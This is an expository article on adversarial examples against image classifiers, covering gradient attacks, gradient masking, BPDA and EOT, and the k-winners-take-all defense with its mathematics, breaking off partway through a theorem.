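# k-winners-take-all as a defense against adversarial examples, and the adaptive attacks that broke it

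## Adversarial examples and the attacks that search for them

k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) is an activation function, the simple operation that a neural network applies to the numbers coming out of each of its layers. It keeps the k largest of them and sets the rest to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed it as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In February 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke it, along with twelve other defenses. Both the proposal and the attack depend on how people look for adversarial examples in the first place.

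The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's label. They found one for every image they tried, usually too small to see. Random changes do far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while a searched-for change roughly one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so the attacker's problem is to find the right direction. Researchers are still studying the phenomenon, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is about why it is so common.

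### Budgets and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines $x'$ as an adversarial example for an input $x$ if the classifier gets $x'$ wrong and the distance between the two is at most some small $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget. Three distances are common for images. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker may therefore change every value at once, as long as none changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

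For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this budget for the public leaderboard of defenses in *RobustBench*, reasoning that a change of this size should never alter what the picture shows. Real attackers need not stay within such budgets. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited, but add that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

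Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right for every perturbation within the budget. The definition is much easier to state than to compute: for $L_p$ budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. What people do in practice is run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the count credits the defender in both cases. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. A better attack can lower it and can never raise it. (Methods that prove a lower bound exist as well, but the bound often sits far below the true value.)

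A CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how loose the bound can be. The network was trained to resist attack and classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the same budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of a stronger attack, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

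### Following the gradient

Every classifier of this kind has a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ classifies an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, far too many to try out combinations. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, removes the need to. It lists, for each of those numbers, how fast the loss rises as that number increases, and backpropagation (the procedure that already computes gradients for training) delivers the entire list in one backward pass through the network. For a small change $\delta$ the loss is then approximately

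$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the choice that makes the right-hand side largest is to move every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

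$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this approximation to explain why invisible changes have such large effects. Each pixel value contributes only a tiny amount, but the contributions add up because they all have the same sign. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the total effect is about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry, whereas changing a single value has an effect of only about 0.03 times the size of its own entry. With random noise, the contributions mostly cancel.

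FGSM trusts the straight-line approximation over the whole distance $\varepsilon$, and for a deep network the approximation may go wrong well before that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget this amounts to clipping each pixel value separately. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; climbing the loss is descending its negative.)

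On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With these settings, three pixel values might start at 120, 47 and 254 and reach 127, 41 and 254 after some steps. If the gradient entries there are +0.03, −0.5 and +0.002, the next step moves the values to 129, 39 and 256, because the attack uses only the signs. The first value is now 9 away from its original, so the projection clips it to 128. The second is exactly 8 away and stays at 39. The third is within the budget but above the maximum pixel value, so it is clipped to 255. The attack then computes the next gradient at 128, 39 and 255.

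PGD became the standard attack partly because of an experiment on how much its starting point matters. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images, and the final losses for any one image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is plausible for the networks they tested, where the gradient is a decent guide to the nearby loss, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a network whose gradient is a bad guide.

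Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA against three other gradient attacks alongside PGD. The C&W attack (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*) minimizes the size of the perturbation, measured by $L_2$ distance in the attack's $L_2$ version, plus a weighted penalty that disappears once the network gives the wrong label. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*) also looks for the smallest $L_2$ change, by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear and stepping to the nearest class boundary. The momentum iterative method, or MIM (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*), works like PGD but steps along a running sum of past gradients, which helps it get past small bumps in the loss.

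MIM maximizes the loss within a fixed $L_\infty$ budget. DeepFool and the $L_2$ version of C&W instead minimize the size of the perturbation, and Dong and colleagues observe that such methods are not guaranteed to return a perturbation within a given $L_\infty$ limit. A network's accuracy against them at 8/255 is therefore an even looser upper bound on its robust accuracy than its accuracy against PGD.

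### Attacks without the gradient

All the attacks so far are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely test defenses against this attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system must not depend on keeping its design secret. Black-box attacks don't use the model's gradient, and there are three kinds, depending on what the attacker can get from the model.

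A transfer attack requires no access to the target. The attacker makes adversarial examples on another network and hopes that they also fool the target, which they often do. In the tests of Dong and colleagues, examples made on one ImageNet classifier (Inception v3) with a plain iterative attack fooled a related one (Inception v4) 22.8% of the time, and adding momentum to the attack raised the figure to 48.8%. Both attacks succeeded every time on the first classifier. Success depends heavily on the choice of the other network, and a weak transfer attack is easy to survive. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under seven PGD steps computed on the network itself, 64.2% against examples from a second network trained in the same way, and 86.0% against examples from a copy trained only on clean images.

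Score-based attacks send inputs to the target and read off its output scores, such as the probability of each class. From these an attacker can compute the loss, and from the loss at a few neighboring points, an estimate of the gradient. The simplest way is finite differences. Nudge one pixel value up by a small $h$, then down by $h$, and divide the change in loss by the distance between the two points:

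$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the change that touches only pixel value $i$. If the loss is 1.20 after a nudge of +0.01 and 1.16 after a nudge of −0.01, the estimated slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2. A full CIFAR-10 gradient costs 6,144 queries this way. A cheaper variant nudges all the pixel values at once along random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and averages:

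$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j.$$

Each direction is weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it, with a negative weight if the loss falls, so the weighted average points roughly toward higher loss. PGD can use this estimate in place of the true gradient.

On a smooth function, finite differences with small nudges approximate the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly, but they are slower and noisier. On a function with jumps, the two methods can give completely different results. Backpropagation computes the slope at a single point and misses a jump right beside it, while a finite difference between points on either side of the jump includes it. The width of the nudge therefore matters, because it sets the scale at which the attacker measures changes in the function.

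Decision-based attacks use only the network's predicted label. Small changes to the image usually leave the label unchanged, so finite differences don't help far from a boundary between classes. One common approach starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified.

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to the best possible white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. A particular white-box attack, however, can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so it is useful to test with both kinds. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) repeats this advice for current vision models. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain, so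 an attack that doesn't use gradients may do better than PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found score-based and decision-based attacks useful in several of their cases for this reason.

### Adversarial training and the usual activation function

The defense with the best record is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

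$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and each round of training approximates it by running PGD (seven steps for CIFAR-10) against the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting images instead of the clean ones. By Danskin's theorem, each update moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is continuously differentiable. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the training loss still fell steadily.

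The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this improvement only against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle that narrow set of inputs and have no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD does make networks more robust, but it reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 architecture on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Progress after that was gradual. In 2021, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, which used extra training data, had 66.56% robust accuracy for the same budget.

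Most of the image classifiers in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation function. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others alone, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 at zero, which is one reason Danskin's conditions fail, but its value never jumps. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is therefore continuous. It consists of many linear pieces that meet at their edges, and a sufficiently small change in the input always produces a small change in the output. PGD relies on this continuity when it uses the gradient at one point as a guide to the next, and k-WTA deliberately removes it.

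## Gradient masking as it was understood by 2018

k-WTA was not the first defense to make gradients useless to an attacker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, called the practice gradient masking. Their simplest example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Its output stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest, so there is no gradient to follow. But an attacker can build a smoothed version of the classifier, and adversarial examples for the smoothed version often fool the original too.

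Papernot and colleagues generalized the trick by sending inputs to a target network and training a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then ran FGSM on the substitute and passed the resulting examples to the target. One target used defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network, but examples from the substitute succeeded however strong the softening was. They argued that distillation had shrunk the target's gradients around the training points, while the substitute still had usable gradients.

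Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. Networks trained on FGSM examples may have no robustness against PGD, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The training loss can be low because there are no adversarial examples nearby, or because the one-step attack no longer finds them. The weights affect both, so training may lower the loss in the second way. In an ImageNet network trained this way, a one-step attack on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 22.0% on clean images, while examples made on another network produced 36.3%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step raised it to only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. That gradient pointed the wrong way even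 though it was larger, on average, than in an ordinarily trained network.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted to the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They used "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defense's design rather than its training, though people now often use the two terms interchangeably. They found three causes of obfuscated gradients.

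A defense shatters gradients when it contains an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with $l$ bits, where bit $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Each bit changes only at its threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

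Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues developed for such layers. Backpropagation multiplies together the derivatives of all the layers. If $J_i$ is the matrix of slopes of layer $i$ and $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, then

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top \cdots J_i^\top \cdots J_n^\top \, v.$$

One useless factor $J_i$ ruins the product, however good the others are. The attacker therefore picks a differentiable function $g$ that roughly matches layer $i$ and runs the input forwards through the real network, including the real layer $i$. On the way back, the slopes of $g$ take the place of the missing ones:

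$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^\top \cdots J_g^\top \cdots J_n^\top \, v.$$

PGD then uses the result like any other gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still run the original network. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

Many defenses clean up the image before classifying it and change it only slightly, so the identity function is a good enough $g$ for them. Suppose the defense rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, so that 0.74 becomes 0.7. The true slope of the rounding at 0.74 is zero. If the loss rises with slope 2 at 0.7, the attacker uses 2 as the slope at 0.74 and pushes the pixel up. Once the pixel passes 0.75, it rounds to 0.8 and the loss changes.

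For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$. Buckman and colleagues had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, against an attack they had designed for it. BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the defense was combined with adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. Xiao and colleagues later argued that BPDA could not work on k-WTA.

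Numerical instability can shatter gradients even in a model with no special layer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in classifiers for voting data to floating-point arithmetic. The trained models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Modifying the loss function made the attack work again.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defenses use fresh randomness each time they classify an input, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. Xie and colleagues, for example, resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position. The strongest attack they tested covered a small, fixed set of draws and left the ImageNet classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible.

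The method that defeated this defense came from work on physical objects. A perturbation that fools a classifier from one angle often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through expectation over transformation (EOT). They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and looked for an input $x'$ that does well on average over all of them:

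$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, and a penalty keeps the visible change small. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern found in this way. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

A randomized defense can be treated as one more random transformation. If $r$ stands for the random choices inside the network $f_r$, the attacker needs the gradient of the average output, which is the average of the gradients:

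$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \cdots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n} \;\approx\; \nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)].$$

(Swapping the gradient and the average like this is valid for a ReLU network, but not in general for a network with jumps.) At every step of PGD, the attacker runs the network $n$ times with new random draws, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the direction of their average. Averaging tends to cancel effects peculiar to single draws. Against random resizing and padding, EOT cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten.

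BPDA deals with shattered gradients and EOT with stochastic ones, and breaking a defense may require both. Guo and colleagues proposed image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean pictures and is both random and non-differentiable. Their strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and combining BPDA with EOT reduced this to 0%.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

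The third cause is the depth of the computation. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to turn the input into a more probable image nearby before classifying it. Backpropagation through such a long computation multiplies many factors together. A thousand factors of 0.9 give about $10^{-46}$, and a thousand factors of 1.1 give about $10^{41}$. The derivative exists in principle, but it can be too small or too large to use.

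Athalye and colleagues proposed getting around the loop by reparameterization. If $g$ is the cleaning procedure, the attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searches over $z$ instead of images. The attacker then only needs the gradient of $f(h(z))$. They found BPDA sufficient against PixelDefend, whose accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

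Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, is a similar defense that replaces the input with the closest image its generative model can produce. The attackers found adversarial examples among the model's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The real version's search for the closest image is imperfect, so it altered these examples. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of inputs because of the same imperfect search.

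Seven of the nine papers relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of these as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly so.

| Defense | Cause of masking | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, including quilting | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
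| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST (digits) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. Local intrinsic dimensionality was intended for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defense. The two methods that did not mask gradients both train on adversarial examples, and the attackers could not disprove the claims for either.

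### Stochastic activation pruning

Of the nine, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is the most similar to k-WTA, because it also sets activations to zero inside the network. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) bases the method on game theory. The best strategy for both attacker and defender is generally random, so SAP makes the network random. It can be applied to a trained network without further training.

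For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, SAP gives each a probability in proportion to its size,

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and draws $r$ times with replacement. An activation survives if it comes up at least once, which happens with probability $q_j = 1 - (1-p_j)^r$. SAP sets the others to zero and divides each survivor by its $q_j$, so that every activation keeps its original value on average.

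In a layer with activations 5, 3, 1 and 1, four draws give survival probabilities of about 0.94, 0.76, 0.34 and 0.34. A surviving 3 becomes about 3.9, and a surviving 1 becomes about 2.9. k-WTA with $k = 2$ would always keep the 5 and the 3 at their original values, so its zeros depend only on the input.

On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered the clean accuracy of a small network from 89.8% to 83.3%. Dhillon and colleagues then ran an iterative attack with a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, half the usual budget. The unprotected network kept 31.0% accuracy. The SAP network kept 76.7% when the attack averaged ten gradients of the SAP network at each step, but only 50.8% when the attack used the gradients of the unprotected network. Dhillon and colleagues noticed that the attack worked better when it ignored the defense, and attributed this to the computation and noise involved in attacking a randomized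 network.

Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients per step, and in addition fixed a numerical problem that came from dividing by values of $q_j$ close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. (They also wrote that the original evaluation had used only single-step attacks, although the SAP paper does contain the iterative results above.)

Their result rested on a mistake, which Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. SAP averages its output over many forward passes, but Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging. To keep the clean accuracy at about 83%, he doubled the number of draws per layer, which prunes less and weakens the defense. The 2018 attack failed against a correct implementation of SAP. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it caused fewer than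 half of the images to be classified as a chosen wrong class, while the success rate was 70% for adversarial examples made on the unprotected network.

That gap suggested how to repair the attack. Dhillon and Carlini applied BPDA with the plain network as the substitute, pruning on the forward pass but not on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. The 2018 verdict on SAP was therefore correct, although the attack behind it was flawed. The erratum also warns that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless it is applied very carefully.

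### The warning signs

A defense can mask gradients without its designers knowing. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five kinds of behavior that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. SAP showed this sign, and so did thermometer encoding with adversarial training, where transferred examples cut accuracy to 67% when the white-box attack of its designers had left 80%.
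- Attacks without a limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a simple reason why they should: with a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more successful attacks.

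If any sign on the list appears, the attack needs work, but Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list may not cover every case of masking. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound, a habit that *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes.

By the end of 2018, researchers expected that hiding a network's gradients would not remove its adversarial examples. Their evidence was a series of failed defenses, and nobody had proved that a network with useless gradients must have adversarial examples. A plausible reason for the failures is that SAP, PixelDefend and random resizing all add something to an ordinary trained network that already has adversarial examples, and an attacker who can approximate that network can find them again. Tramèr and colleagues picked k-WTA for their 2020 study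 because a defense that masked its gradients on purpose and still resisted attack would have contradicted this expectation.

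## The 2019 proposal and how it makes a network discontinuous

Xiao and colleagues knew how earlier defenses of this kind had failed. Several studies had also suggested that a highly accurate classifier will always have adversarial examples. If that is true, removing the examples would lower accuracy, so they asked whether the examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". The examples would still exist within the usual perturbation budget, but attackers could not find them.

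Thermometer encoding, random resizing and stochastic activation pruning had also tried to keep attackers from using a network's gradient. Xiao and colleagues thought those defenses failed because they only hid a gradient that an attacker could still approximate. They wanted a network with no gradient to approximate, so they chose an activation function that makes the output jump at a very large number of inputs.

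### The activation function

For a layer with values $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$, k-WTA computes

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two values tie for the last place, the one with the lower index wins. With the values 0.8, −0.2, −0.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.9 and $k = 3$, the function keeps 1.7, 1.1 and 0.9. ReLU would keep the 0.8 as well. ReLU looks at each value separately, while under k-WTA the fate of one value depends on all the others: if the 0.9 drops to 0.7, the 0.8 survives although it has not changed. (Winner-take-all networks go back to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s, and Majani and colleagues extended them to K winners in 1989, but those early versions output only yes-or-no values.)

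Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues set a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 rather than a single $k$ for the whole network. Each layer keeps $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ of its $N$ values. They saw no clear gain from varying the ratio across layers, and most of their experiments use $\gamma = 0.1$ or $\gamma = 0.2$.

In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a stack of $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ values. Xiao and colleagues got the best results by flattening the entire stack into one vector of length $C \cdot H \cdot W$ and picking winners from the whole vector rather than within each channel. A strong edge in one corner of the picture can therefore switch off a unit that responds to the opposite corner. In ResNet-18, the network in their main experiments, the first layer usually outputs 64 channels of 32 × 32 values on CIFAR-10, or 65,536 values in total.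 With $\gamma = 0.1$, k-WTA keeps 6,553 of them.

Applying k-winners-take-all to $N$ numbers takes time proportional to $N$, as ReLU does, because it is enough to find the $k$-th largest and compare the rest with it. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, assumed a full sort and gave the running time as $N \log N$. The difference hardly matters in practice, since matrix multiplication takes up most of a network's running time.

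Nothing else in the network changes, and the usual training algorithms still work. But training is slow at low sparsity ratios, because each image uses only a small part of the network and different images use different parts. A small part can also represent less than the whole. Xiao and colleagues therefore lowered $\gamma$ gradually. For their networks with $\gamma = 0.1$ and no adversarial training, they trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) at $\gamma = 0.2$, then reduced the ratio by 0.005 every two epochs until it reached 0.1. They describe the overhead as small. The 20 reductions take 40 epochs, for a total of 90, compared with 80 for their ReLU networks.

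### What happens when two units swap places

The activation pattern of a layer is the set of its winners,

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\, i : x_i \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values in } x \,\},$$

where $x$ stands for the layer's values before k-WTA. The next layer multiplies the surviving values by a weight matrix $W$ and so computes $W\phi_k(x)$, which is the sum of $W_i x_i$ over the winners, with $W_i$ the column of weights attached to unit $i$.

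Suppose the input to the network changes smoothly, so that the values in $x$ also change smoothly. The pattern can change only when the weakest winner, unit $i$, and the strongest loser, unit $j$, trade places. At that moment the two values are equal. Call their common value $x^*$. Just before the swap, unit $i$ contributes $W_i x^*$ to the sum and unit $j$ contributes nothing. Just after it, unit $j$ contributes $W_j x^*$ and unit $i$ contributes nothing. All the other contributions are the same on both sides, so the sum jumps by

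$$(W_j - W_i)\, x^*.$$

A small example shows the size of the effect. A layer has three values $(3, x_2, x_3)$ and keeps the $k = 2$ largest, and the single output unit has weights $(1, 1, -1)$. The attacker controls a small change $t$, with $x_2 = 2 - t$ and $x_3 = 1.9 + t$. At $t = 0.05$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ both equal 1.95.

| $t$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output with k-WTA | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
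| 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 5.00 | 3.10 |
| 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 4.96 | 3.02 |
| just before the swap | 1.95 | 1.95 | 4.95 | 3.00 |
| just after the swap | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.06 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 2.98 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

The formula gives the same drop: $(-1 - 1) \times 1.95 = -3.9$. The ReLU layer keeps all three values throughout, and its output passes through 3.0 without a jump.

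Backpropagation still computes a slope through the k-WTA layer by treating the current winners as fixed, passing their slopes through unchanged and setting the other slopes to zero. This gives a slope of −1 on either side of the swap, but between $t = 0.04$ and $t = 0.06$ the output falls by 3.92, an average slope of −196. The computed slope has the right sign here, but if the third weight is 3 instead of −1, the output jumps up at the swap, from 4.95 to 8.85, while the slope just before it is still −1. An attacker just before the swap who follows the gradient to raise the output will move away from the jump.

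The term "undefined gradient" is therefore slightly misleading. The gradient is undefined only where two values tie, and an attack will almost never land on such a point. Everywhere else, backpropagation computes it correctly. Thermometer encoding differs in that its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But with k-winners-take-all, even a correct gradient at one point gives the attacker no information about the jumps around it.

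When all activation patterns are fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. A k-WTA network is therefore piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, but Xiao and colleagues point out that its pieces are disconnected. For a single layer, each piece is a convex region bounded by flat surfaces on which a winner ties with a loser. A layer with 6,553 winners and 58,983 losers has about 387 million winner-loser pairs, although only a few matter near any given input.

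### Why a smaller sparsity ratio makes larger jumps

The jump is proportional to $x^*$, the value at which the swap takes place, which is always the $k$-th largest value in the layer. Keeping fewer units therefore makes $x^*$ larger, and with $k = 1$ it is the largest value in the layer. Xiao and colleagues concluded that a smaller $\gamma$ should make adversarial examples harder to find.

But according to the earlier version of the paper, a smaller $\gamma$ also makes the boundaries between linear pieces sparser, "exposing more gradients to the attacker". The table below estimates both effects for a layer of 65,536 units whose values follow a standard normal distribution, as they roughly would with random weights. The figures come from a rough calculation, not from the paper. The last column counts the winners that drop out when the input changes by 1% of its length in a typical direction.

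| $\gamma$ | Winners | Value at the swap, $x^*$ | Swaps for a 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,768 | 0 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 13,107 | 0.84 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 6,553 | 1.28 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 3,276 | 1.64 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 655 | 2.33 | 7 |

At $\gamma = 0.5$ there are many swaps, but they have almost no effect because the swapped units have values near zero, so the layer behaves much like ReLU. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes each jump about 50% larger and reduces the number of swaps by more than a third. As $\gamma$ falls, the loss of swaps or the network's shrinking capacity should eventually outweigh the growth of the jumps, and in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, measured robustness did peak at around $\gamma = 0.1$.

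They also write that a jump "can be arbitrarily large", since the columns $W_i$ and $W_j$ may differ by any amount. The formula allows this, but one swap has little effect in a wide layer. With 6,553 winners and random weights, it shifts the next layer's values by only about 1% of their typical size. The jump is large in the three-unit example because one swap replaces half of the winners. A large jump in a real network's output requires many swaps at once, or later layers that amplify a few.

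### Theorem 1: how close together the jumps are

Jumps matter to an attacker only if some lie within the perturbation budget. Theorem 1 of Xiao and colleagues is meant to show that some do. It concerns a single layer that computes $Wx + b$ and then applies k-WTA. The input $x$ has $m$ numbers, and the layer has $l$ units. The weights $W$ are random draws from a normal distribution and the biases $b$ are zero, as they might be before training.

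Multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies every value in such a layer by the same constant and leaves the winners unchanged. The theorem therefore ignores changes of that kind and measures the distance from $x$ to another input $x'$ by the perpendicular part $d(x, x')$, where

$$x' = c \cdot \left(x + d(x, x')\, x_\perp\right)$$

for some scalar $c$ and a unit vector $x_\perp$ at right angles to $x$. In geometric terms, $d(x,x')/\|x\|$ is the tangent of the angle between the two inputs. The theorem then runs as follows. If the layer is wide enough that

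$$l \ge \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma \beta} \cdot \log \frac{m}{\gamma \beta}\right),$$

then with overwhelming probability $\mathcal{A}(Wx+b) \neq \mathcal{A}(Wx'+b)$ for every $x'$ with $d^2(x,x')/\|x\|_2^2 \ge \beta$. The symbol $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. In words, every input that differs from $x$ by more than a certain angle has a different set of winners, and the wider the layer, the smaller the angle can be.

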